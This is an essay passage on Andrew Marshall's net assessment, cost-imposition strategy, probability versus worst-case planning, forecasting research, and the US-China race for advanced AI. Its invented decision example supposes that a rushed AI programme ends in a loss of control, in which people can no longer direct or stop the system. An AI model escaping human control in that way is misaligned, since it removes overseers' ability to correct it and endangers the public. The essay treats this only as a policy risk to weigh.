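Marshall's 1972 report described the arms competition as "for planning purposes, endless" and recommended steering it towards American strengths. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger turned that recommendation into a Pentagon programme, the Competitive Strategies Initiative, largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990) reviewed the programme for the Pentagon office that ran it.

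Planners had to match a lasting American strength against a lasting Soviet weakness and think through at least three steps: an American move, the Soviet response and the American answer. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* uses stealth aircraft as its example. If the United States built aircraft that Soviet radar could hardly detect, Moscow might have to spend tens of billions of roubles on new air defences. By the time it had done so, the United States would have its next weapon ready.

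Some of the programme's aims were calming, at least on paper. Planners wanted to move the competition into "more stable and less threatening areas", for example by getting the Soviets to concentrate on defence rather than attack. They also accepted that the United States should not compete in some areas. But they hoped to surprise the Soviets with unexpected capabilities and to make them doubt that a major part of their forces would work. A government with such doubts has a reason to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to use the ones it has before it loses them.

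The Soviet press reacted with alarm. Andre reports that scores of articles appeared between the autumn of 1987 and the winter of 1988, many by Georgiy Arbatov, who directed the leading Soviet institute for studying the United States. Soviet writers foresaw bad outcomes for their country that, in Andre's view, the American planners had played down or overlooked. The programme's council was concerned enough to want a yearly intelligence report on Soviet responses.

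Competitive thinking also spread to arms control. In February 1988 the council concluded that negotiations were partly a contest. The programme's staff listed promising Western weapons to protect in the talks and studied which Soviet capabilities the West should try to constrain. Some officials had already worried that the nearly finished treaty banning intermediate-range missiles would restrict useful non-nuclear weapons. Negotiators need to know what they would give up under a treaty, but a government that looks for advantage in every proposal may overlook agreements that would make both sides safer.

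Even so, Washington and Moscow signed that treaty in December 1987, and a year later Mikhail Gorbachev announced large cuts in Soviet troops. The initiative did not prevent this thaw and probably did little to cause it, because it hardly changed what the Pentagon bought. Asked for examples, one of the armed services called its entire current budget plan a competitive strategy. Service leaders feared for their existing programmes, and a restrictive memorandum in November 1988 effectively ended the initiative. In 1990 Congress's auditors reported that computer simulations had not clearly validated the initiative's proposals.

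### Did American bombers drain Soviet offensive forces?

Supporters of competitive strategies often point to American bombers as a success that came before the programme. Weinberger cited the bombers' ability to penetrate Soviet airspace as a historical example in his annual reports to Congress.

The reasoning drew on Marshall and Joseph Loftus's work on Soviet habits, which according to Balzer (2024) also shaped the thinking of James Schlesinger, the defence secretary who brought Marshall to the Pentagon. A new American bomber would give generals in the powerful Soviet air defence service an argument for more radars, fighters and missiles. Bomber crews can choose where to cross a frontier, so the Soviet Union would have to defend tens of thousands of kilometres against a few hundred aircraft. Money spent on these defences could not buy missiles aimed at the United States. Bombers also take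 hours to arrive, so they are less suited than missiles to a surprise attack.

The strongest claim is that the B-1 bomber, which President Carter cancelled in 1977 and President Reagan revived, imposed disproportionate costs on the Soviet military and made it invest in air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities". Krepinevich and two colleagues argued this, according to CSBA's *In the News* (2012).

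| Soviet response | Air defence | Offensive forces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new American bomber, so no response | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Moves money from offence to air defence | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Raises the budget to pay for air defence | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Raises the budget and builds more offensive weapons too | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Krepinevich and his colleagues describe the second row, the only one in which the Soviet Union becomes less dangerous to the United States. In the third row, it bears a heavier economic burden but has as many offensive weapons as before. In the fourth, the bomber has contributed to an arms race. Air defence spending rises to 40 in all three rows, so the rise alone cannot show which one happened. If the Soviets would have spent 40 without the new bomber, the bomber had no effect.

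The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defence, and by the 1980s about half a million people served in the force. But it had made air defence a separate service in the late 1940s and put missiles around Moscow in the 1950s, long before the B-1. Those early decisions were partly a response to American bombers, which makes the general theory plausible, but they also suggest that much of the later spending would have happened even without the B-1. In 1978 the Soviet general staff transferred almost half of the air defence service's units to regional commanders, which shows that the service's influence was not simply growing.

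The evidence that the money came out of offensive forces is weaker still. The Soviet Union went on deploying new missiles with several warheads during the 1970s and 1980s. It might have built more if it had not been worried about American bombers, but historians lack accurate Soviet budget figures that could settle this. American officials did not study the question closely at the time either. Marshall recalled, in a passage Andre quotes, that in the earlier attempts he knew of to shape Soviet spending "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis". The benefits had seemed almost self-evident to the officials involved.

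Desch also finds a contradiction in Marshall's thinking. In the 1950s and 1960s Marshall argued that internal politics drove Soviet weapons decisions much more than American actions did, yet cost imposition works only if the Soviets respond to American actions. A defender could reply that internal politics determined which American actions the Soviets responded to, and how. On that view, a strong air defence service would overreact to bombers even if the rest of the Soviet government would not. This makes the theory consistent, but planners would then need detailed knowledge of a secretive government to predict how it will respond to a new weapon.

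Without such knowledge, officials can use "imposing costs" to excuse almost any purchase. A Pentagon planner, writing for Brookings (2016), recalled dropping his opposition to a programme when a colleague said that it would impose costs on an adversary, an argument he did not understand but could not rebut. He later found that officials used the phrase to mean different things and that histories of the subject did not directly explain how cost imposition works.

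### China and AirSea Battle

In the 1990s, when many in Washington expected China to become a partner, the Office of Net Assessment concluded that China was building the means to overturn the American-led order. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defence of the office published by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this conclusion prescient.

The office worried that Chinese missiles, submarines and aircraft could keep American ships and planes out of the western Pacific. In October 2008 it helped pay for Pacific Vision, an Air Force war game about such a conflict. According to *Avoiding War with China*, the game convinced others in the Pentagon that they had to face up to China, and Air Force staff in the Pacific used its conclusions to sketch a plan called AirSea Battle. Under this plan, the Navy and Air Force would develop weapons and tactics to break through Chinese defences.

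The U.S. Naval Institute traces the name AirSea Battle to a 1992 paper by James Stavridis, then a Navy commander. CSBA analysts who had taken part in the Pentagon's war games published two reports on AirSea Battle in February and May 2010, before the Pentagon had clearly announced the concept. The reports focused on China, so many people first understood the concept as a plan to attack it.

In a *Washington Post* article excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Air-Sea Battle and the Office of Net Assessment* (2012), Greg Jaffe reported that the Air-Sea Battle concept had angered the Chinese military. He wrote that some Army and Marine Corps officers thought it far too expensive, and that some Asia analysts worried that conventional strikes on China could start a nuclear war. If American aircraft bombed missile bases or command posts on the mainland, Chinese leaders might not be able to tell whether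 the United States was also trying to destroy their nuclear weapons.

These criticisms support the charge that net assessment can sharpen a rivalry. But China was massing missiles opposite Taiwan well before 2010, so AirSea Battle cannot explain that earlier build-up. The concept may have strengthened the Chinese military's case for building more, but Chinese anger alone does not prove that it did. In January 2015 the Pentagon dropped the name and adopted a broader concept that also gave the Army and Marines a role.

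Colonel Kenneth Ekman, in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, considered whether the bomber strategy could work again. He compared Chinese missiles, air defences and fighters and found that each offered the United States a different degree of advantage. He concluded that cost imposition is "not a panacea" and can succeed only if American planners predict Chinese responses correctly and count the full cost to the United States, including any loss of security.

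### Did Marshall inflate threats?

Desch argues that Marshall consistently took a gloomy view of the Soviet Union and pushed his ideas "to their most hawkish extremes". Marshall contributed to Team B, the 1976 panel that overestimated Soviet forces. He also favoured nuclear weapons able to destroy Soviet missiles before launch, the kind that gives a rival the most reason to build more.

Desch's sharpest criticism concerns the missile gap. Through Loftus, Marshall had seen secret intelligence on the size of the Soviet arsenal, and Desch thinks he should have realized from it that the gap was a myth. Marshall was a consultant to the Gaither Committee, an official panel that helped spread the alarm, and he apparently failed to change its mind. He later worked for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign, which made the gap an issue. But this happened more than a decade before the Office of Net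 Assessment existed, so the criticism applies more to Marshall than to net assessment as a method.

Desch's criticism of Marshall on China is milder, and is more about priorities than exaggeration. He agrees that China's rise is the main strategic challenge facing the United States, but says other strategists reached this conclusion independently. He also thinks Marshall's preoccupation with China and new military technology led him to ignore terrorism before September 2001.

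Marshall's retirement set off a wider argument. The Diplomat's *Is the Pentagon's Andrew Marshall the Leo Strauss of Military Analysis* (2015) criticized most commentators for taking sides without much nuance. It listed several headlines, including one by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis declaring that Marshall "Hasn't Had a New Idea Since the 1970s". Going stale is a different fault from inflating threats, although an analyst who kept applying lessons from the Soviet rivalry could easily misread China.

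Marshall's defenders make claims that are just as sweeping. *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019), a tribute the Foreign Policy Research Institute published shortly after his death, credits him with contributing to "the avoidance of World War III". Nobody can test that claim, because too many other things also helped prevent a third world war. The office's forecast about China is easier to judge. It was right about capabilities, since China did acquire the forces the office expected. Whether China intends to overturn the American-led order is still in dispute, and its growing forces do not settle the question.

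### The method and the policies its users choose

Marshall once advised Donald Rumsfeld to think of the competition with the Soviet Union as a game of chess, but never told him which moves to make. A defender of net assessment can therefore blame officials rather than the method for any escalation that followed.

The Soviet case shows why this defence is partly right. If an assessor finds that the Soviet Union is weaker than it looks, a defence secretary could conclude that the danger is smaller and spend less. He could offer Moscow a treaty, since a strained economy gives it a reason to accept limits. Or he could spend more, hoping that Moscow could not keep up. Eliot Wilson, a former British parliamentary official, credits Marshall with the last conclusion in *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (The Hill, 2025). He writes that Marshall recognized how far others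 overrated Soviet strength and thought that a determined United States could bring the Soviet Union down.

A lower estimate of the threat does not always calm a rivalry. A government may prefer to negotiate if a rival looks unbeatable, but signs of weakness can tempt it to apply pressure. Desch asks why Marshall felt such urgency about the competition if he knew that the Soviet economy was in deep trouble. A plausible answer is that he saw the trouble as an opportunity, and that a poor country with thousands of nuclear warheads is still dangerous.

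Still, the method influences the choice. People trained to look for a rival's weaknesses are more likely to suggest ways to exploit them than terms for a settlement. But the same knowledge can also help in negotiations. Marshall's idea for the 1958 talks on surprise attack was a trade in which each side could inspect the forces it feared most, and it depended on understanding Soviet fears. Britain set up an Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in 2020 partly to "ask uncomfortable questions of ourselves". An office that focuses on its own side's mistakes is less likely to alarm a rival.

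### Does closing the office make miscalculation more likely?

Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025. In RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), Yang Zi, who studies China at a university in Singapore, warned that the closure would make the United States more likely to misjudge Chinese intentions and stumble into escalation. Yang expected that fewer people would study how Chinese leaders think about war, and that analysts scattered around the Pentagon might adjust their findings to please the president, making it easier for China to deceive them.

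The concern about political pressure has some basis. A Pentagon social media account welcomed the closure and linked the office to what it called the "Russian collusion hoax". The office had paid Stefan Halper, a researcher who was also an FBI informant in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Analysts who saw the Pentagon's post could reasonably become more cautious about reporting unwelcome findings.

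The claim about expertise is harder to accept in full. The office had only about a dozen staff, and American intelligence agencies employ many more people who study China. The office added a comparison with American forces, made by people who did not answer to the services being compared. Losing that comparison could still lead to miscalculation. If nobody tells a defence secretary that American forces would struggle in a war over Taiwan, he may take risks he would otherwise avoid. Officials could also exaggerate China's strength and arm against a threat that is smaller than it looks.

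Yang also values the office for reasons that have little to do with calming rivalries. He credits it with advocating AirSea Battle and says it helped American leaders impose costs on rivals and exploit their vulnerabilities. He calls its closure a major win for China. Such an office can make a government both less likely to blunder into war and a stronger competitor, but the government's rival will mainly notice the second effect. Yang gives no example of a net assessment that stopped officials from misjudging a rival.

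## Can probabilities replace worst cases?

Probabilities can replace worst cases in many decisions. A planner who knows roughly how likely a threat is, and how bad each mistake would be, has little reason to assume the worst. Worst-case planning is easiest to defend for rare or distant disasters, where probabilities are least reliable because forecasters have almost no track record.

Putting probabilities on threats differs from net assessment. A probability estimate answers one defined question, such as whether a country will attack its neighbour before the end of next year, and anyone can check the answer later. A net assessment produces a diagnosis, such as that a military balance is getting worse, and need not give the odds of a war.

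Andrew Marshall wanted analysts to express uncertainty better, but the clearest evidence of this comes from before he ran the Office of Net Assessment. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a memo he sent to the heads of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in June 1973, when he chaired a National Security Council committee that reviewed intelligence reports. He called the agencies' methods of conveying uncertainty unsatisfactory and attached a RAND paper on other methods, most of them numerical. It is unclear whether he later asked for numerical probabilities in net assessments, because most of those assessments are still secret. Bracken's account of net assessment emphasizes scenarios, war games and trends.

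### Sherman Kent's odds

Sherman Kent, a historian who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, had been working on the same problem since 1951. In March of that year the board, which he had recently joined, called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

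Ten years later a similar phrase misled President Kennedy. Officers who reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs thought it had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable, though the report's author later said he had meant "not too good".

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers.

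| Chance that something is true or will happen | Kent's phrase |
|---|---|
| 100% | Certainty |
| 93%, give or take about 6 | Almost certain |
| 75%, give or take about 12 | Probable |
| 50%, give or take about 10 | Chances about even |
| 30%, give or take about 10 | Probably not |
| 7%, give or take about 5 | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | Impossibility |

They kept the word "possible" for things neither certain nor impossible whose odds nobody could estimate. They meant it to appear without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct", and to alert readers that they might need a contingency plan. Analysts also used "could" both as a synonym for "possible" and as shorthand for a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop such a radar". Kent thought the two uses were close but not identical. A list of capabilities therefore gives readers little information about odds, and a reader who treats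 every item on it as equally threatening is planning for the worst case, even if the analyst didn't present the list that way.

Kent acknowledged a weakness of the chart in a footnote. A government should take a 30 per cent chance of something dangerous seriously, but an analyst who follows the chart will call it "unlikely", which sounds like a reason to ignore it. Writing "30 per cent" avoids the problem.

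Kent gave up on getting all the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary. He called his opponents "poets", and they accused him of giving language a false precision. Even sympathetic colleagues did not always follow his chart. When Abbot Smith, who had written about gross and net capability in 1956, later summarized Kent's rules, he took "probably" to mean a chance of about 60 per cent, which is below Kent's range. But Kent recalled, in a passage that Marchio quotes, that under General Daniel Graham the DIA printed his chart inside the cover of its estimates and used his vocabulary rigorously.

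In January 1976 the DIA began putting percentages into some of its reports, after senior Pentagon officials had complained about vague language. General Samuel Wilson, the agency's director during the later stages of the practice, reasoned that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and although only 128 replied, most of them liked the percentages. From July the agency gave percentages for all major judgements in one of its main series of reports. Marchio found that the practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer.

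### How accurate the forecasts have been

Smith (1969) doubted that anyone could score intelligence estimates. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he says he tried and gave up. Many judgements were so easy that getting them right proved nothing. Others could not be checked, for example because they predicted how a country would respond to an American action that never took place.

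A Canadian intelligence unit later made it possible to score its forecasts by giving them numerical probabilities. From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10 to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. The versions sent to policy-makers left the numbers out. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, asked two experts from outside the unit to determine what had actually happened. Excluding forecasts without numbers and those with unclear outcomes left 1,514 to score.

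They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, and 94 per cent of their forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent.

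The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes shifted most of the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent, for example from 75 to 90 and from 25 to 10, the typical gap between the forecasts and how often events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Underconfident analysts give unlikely events too high a probability, so they overstate the risk of an unlikely attack. The analysts were most underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policy-makers.

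The exclusions did not produce this result. When Mandel and Barnes scored the forecasts with unclear outcomes as partly right or unknown, the average rose only to 0.090, and when they counted vague forecasts such as "could" as 50 per cent, it rose to 0.097. They repeated the exercise in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) with 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", and found similar accuracy and the same underconfidence. They also found no sign that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

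The 2014 study left out conditional forecasts, which take the form "if X happens, Y is likely to follow" and made up 15 per cent of the judgements in the reports. Arms planners need these forecasts most. A government deciding whether to build a new bomber wants to know how its rival would respond, and neither study shows how well analysts answer that kind of question.

People outside the intelligence agencies have also forecast well. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five research teams forecast world events, such as clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, by answering questions the intelligence agencies chose. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years, which covered more than 200 questions, in *Forecasting Tournaments*. They ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, so they were reporting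 their own success, though by IARPA's scoring.

The project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. It was 60 per cent more accurate than the simple average of volunteers who worked alone without training, and 40 per cent more accurate than the other teams. The largest improvement came from the statistical methods for combining forecasts, which included moving the average closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and letting them work together each improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. The project also put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters into special teams, and these "superforecasters" did not slip back towards the average the following year.

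The evidence for the claim that these amateurs beat professional spies is weaker. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's methods were 34.7 per cent more accurate than a prediction market run for intelligence employees, on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They say they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and they admit that the company's website had been imprecise about this.

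The market may also be a poor stand-in for what the agencies tell policy-makers, so researchers have tried to compare it with written intelligence reports. Because the reports rarely contained numbers, analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too Soon to Tell if the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate than Intelligence Reports*, a critique of one such comparison, points out that those estimates closely matched the analysts' own opinions. The estimates may therefore reflect the analysts' views more than the content of the reports, which is the problem Kent found in 1951.

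All these results concern a narrow range of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament mostly asked about events between a month and a year ahead, and its organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. Worst-case planning usually concerns events that are less likely or further away. If a forecaster correctly gave each of a hundred independent events a 1 per cent chance, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance that none of them happened, so it would take many more forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a complacent one. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy of past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to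 judge.

Longer-range military forecasts also deserve little confidence, as Wohlstetter showed by collecting American forecasts that underestimated Soviet missile forces. A government that replaced worst-case planning with probabilities would sometimes find that the danger was greater than it had assumed.

### Rushing or keeping a steady pace in AI

The two approaches can lead to opposite choices, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government is developing advanced AI and does not know how far its rival has got. It can rush by cutting safety testing, or keep a steady pace. The losses below are in arbitrary units and include harm from both accidents and falling behind.

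| | Rival far behind (70% likely) | Rival close (25%) | Rival ahead (5%) | Worst case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30.5 |
| Steady pace | 5 | 35 | 80 | 80 | 16.25 |

A worst-case planner compares 40 with 80 and rushes. The expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For the steady pace it is:

0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.05 × 80 = 3.5 + 8.75 + 4 = 16.25

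By this measure the steady pace is much better, because rushing is expensive in the most likely case, when the rival is far behind.

The 5 per cent estimate for "ahead" can be rough. If the chance of "close" stays at 25 per cent, rushing becomes the better choice only when the chance of "ahead" passes about 27 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 2 or 15 per cent can therefore agree on the steady pace. If they disagree about whether it is 15 or 40 per cent, more intelligence on the rival's progress would be worth gathering.

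A planner who weighs probabilities still accounts for disasters. If falling behind a rival caused a loss of more than 365 units instead of 80, rushing would have the lower expected loss even at a probability of 5 per cent.

Suppose that rushing also carries a 5 per cent chance of a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the system, and that this outcome counts as a loss of 100. The worst case is now 100 for rushing and still 80 for the steady pace, so the worst-case planner switches to the steady pace even though nothing about the rival has changed. The expected loss from rushing rises only from 30.5 to about 34, and the steady pace remains the better choice.

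The worst-case rule's advice therefore depends on which worst cases planners count. Using the same rule, a defence official who lists only the danger of falling behind will conclude that the government must rush, while a safety researcher who lists only accidents will conclude that it must not. If the steady pace also carried a small chance of a loss of control, both options would have a worst case of 100 and the rule would not favour either. A planner who compares expected losses could still distinguish a 5 per cent chance of losing control from a 1 per cent chance.

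The rival's position is fixed in the table, so rushing may look safer than it is. A rival that learned of the rush might cut its own testing and speed up. Researchers study this kind of reaction in formal models of races with hidden information.

### When worst-case rules make sense

Decision theorists call the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad "maximin". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has studied it mainly as a guide for regulators, writes in *Maximin* (2020) that it is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but he describes conditions in which it is attractive. In some of them, the worst case is so harmful that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours preventing it, as when the harm from falling behind exceeds 365 units in the AI example.

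The harder case is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. Kent used "possible" without a modifier to express much the same idea. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years, and doubts that there is any basis for putting the chance at 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

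Sunstein's defence of maximin builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the riskier option could lead to an outcome the chooser can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the danger must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50.

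Many economists object that people would follow maximin only if they were infinitely afraid of risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the odds, whereas the rule is meant for cases where they don't. Other economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that such cases exist, because every choice implies some estimate of the odds. Sunstein answers that this does not give the estimate any basis, since his dogs' choices about passing cars and strangers imply probabilities too.

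Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely does not solve the problem, and Sunstein calls that assumption arbitrary. In the AI example, it would give each of the three cases a one-third chance. If the danger of a loss of control is left out, rushing would have an expected loss of about 33, compared with 40 for the steady pace. The government would therefore rush because of probabilities that nobody had any evidence for.

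Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. In the original table, rushing protects the government from a loss of 80 but leaves it 25 units worse off than it would be at the steady pace whenever the rival is far behind. That is a lot to give up, so Rawls's second condition fails and maximin is a poor guide even if the probabilities are unknown. The case for maximin would be strong if the government gave up almost nothing by testing a system for another week and the testing might prevent a loss of control. But almost any method would then lead to the same choice, and Sunstein concedes that the argument for maximin is close to trivial in such easy cases.

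He also thinks pure uncertainty is rare, since analysts can often at least say that a chance is above 1 per cent and below 5. In the AI example, a range of 2 to 15 per cent for "ahead" settles the choice, but a range of 10 to 50 per cent does not, because the choice depends on whether the true figure is above or below 27 per cent. Friedman goes further in *War and Chance*, a book on how foreign policy officials handle uncertainty, and argues that some decisions are nearly impossible to make well without estimating probabilities in detail. The AI example with the wider range fits his argument.

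### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, according to Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda leaders. He told officials that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though they certainly were.

Cheney was right that a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is serious. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which would justify a large effort to find the scientists and stop them. But treating the attack as certain means counting all 100,000 deaths, and this makes much more dangerous responses look reasonable. A war that removed the threat but killed 20,000 people would seem to save a net 80,000 lives, even though it would kill twenty times as many people as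 it could be expected to save. Suskind thought this kind of reasoning helped to bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where inspectors later found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons that the American government had warned about.

The doctrine also contradicts itself if officials apply it evenly. An invasion would almost always carry at least a 1 per cent chance of causing its own disaster, such as a wider war, and officials would have to treat that disaster as certain too. In practice they apply the rule to the danger they already fear most.

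American officials responded more sensibly to another unlikely threat in 1962. That September the intelligence agencies argued in a secret estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Smith thought the analysts had meant that a deployment was unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts and pressed for U-2 spy flights over the island. The CIA's collection of Kent's essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), credits those flights with discovering the missiles. The flights carried some risk, since Cuba had Soviet air defence missiles, but far less than an invasion, and they could show whether the fear was justified.

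### Invented and politicised numbers

The same collection shows how little officials may welcome a reassuring estimate. In the late 1940s the CIA's first analysts reported on the limits of Soviet military power. Their reports undercut much of the case for funding large peacetime forces and made them enemies throughout the defence establishment. Expressing a threat as a probability does not remove the pressure to exaggerate it, and may give officials a more convincing way to do so. In the AI example, someone who wants to rush only has to persuade colleagues that the chance of the rival being ahead is 30 per cent instead of 5. He can also exaggerate how bad falling behind would be.

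Officials can get invented numbers without meaning to distort anything. Kent described how policy-makers demanded figures that nobody could know, such as how many long-range missiles China would have in 1970. They flattered the analysts as the experts and threatened to ask less qualified people if the analysts refused. The analysts sometimes gave in and called the result an assumption for planning instead of an estimate. Once they had to guess how a foreign country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated the tables from the text.

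Readers drop the warnings anyway. Smith noted that the 1962 estimate on Cuba never said outright that the Soviets would "probably" not send missiles, yet Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had advised the president "without reservation" that they would not. Smith concluded that when an estimate says something will "probably" happen and it does not, senior officials call the estimate wrong. Officials who treat every number this way give analysts a reason to exaggerate the danger, because nobody blames analysts much for predicting a war that does not happen.

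Vague words do not remove these pressures. An official who wants to frighten his colleagues can call almost anything a "serious possibility" and never be proved wrong. If he says 30 per cent, others can ask for his evidence and compare his forecasts with events over several years, as Mandel and Barnes did. That comparison is too slow to help with a single decision about a rival's secret AI programme, and it works only if someone keeps the forecasts and is free to publish the results. For such a decision, officials can state the range of probabilities they find plausible and the probability at which their choice would change. Colleagues who think the chance of a rival being ahead is nowhere near 27 per cent would then know what to challenge.

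## How has the rule entered the AI rivalry between the United States and China?

American officials seldom cite the capabilities rule when they discuss artificial intelligence, but many of their arguments resemble it. They often focus on what China could do with the most advanced AI and give much less attention to whether China is trying to build it. Because AI is hard to measure and its most dangerous uses are still hypothetical, this reasoning easily becomes worst-case planning. Fear of China is not the only motive, since companies and officials also invoke the rivalry to win sales, contracts and looser regulation.

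### The case for getting there first

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, made AI the subject of its top recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work and would surpass the sharpest human minds. The Commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. Neither measure concerned safety testing. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

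They reasoned that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where being first brings lasting advantages. They thought China's heavy spending and rapid progress put American leadership in danger. The Commission's detailed findings were less alarming. It judged that the United States was ahead in total computing power and AI models and, together with its allies, in advanced chips, and it said China was having "mixed success". Its findings on Chinese AI covered economic growth and military uses such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making, but did not mention a Chinese programme to build AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

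Under Kehm's doctrine, the Commission would have tested each American option against a full list of possibilities, including that China starts a crash programme in response to an American one and that a hurried American programme ends in a loss of control. Instead it concentrated on the possibility that China gets to AGI first, and recommended the option that addresses it. It also assumed a hostile purpose, since its report described China as seeking to displace the United States as the leading global power.

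A defender of the Commission could reply that if the first country to build AGI gains a permanent advantage, proof of a Chinese programme would come too late. McNamara reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences, and the United States built extra warheads against a threat that hardly materialized.

The Trump administration made winning the race official policy. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House issued in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement in which President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative because America's competitors were racing to exploit the same technologies. According to Asia Times, the plan contains more than 90 federal actions and predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.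 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, in a statement reproduced in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten.

The Commission wanted to reach one particular technology first, whereas the plan sought a lead in the whole industry. Dominance is a harder goal to stop pursuing, because in the arms-race model two countries never stop building if each wants more than the other has. The plan would also worry Chinese planners whichever method they used. Planners who follow the capabilities rule would count American chips and data centres, and those who study intentions would read the president's words about dominance.

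According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), one of Trump's first acts on returning to office was to rescind President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. The action plan then called for removing barriers to innovation.

### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress and calling for global cooperation. Trump played down such calls. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump as saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so.

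Trump's two claims support different policies. A country that is far ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this as one reason when he argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely. He thought America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. But if winning is all that matters, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down. Officials who want a lead for the sake of safety should therefore state in advance how large it must be before they slow down. Otherwise, they can make the same argument for speed whether China is two months or two years behind.

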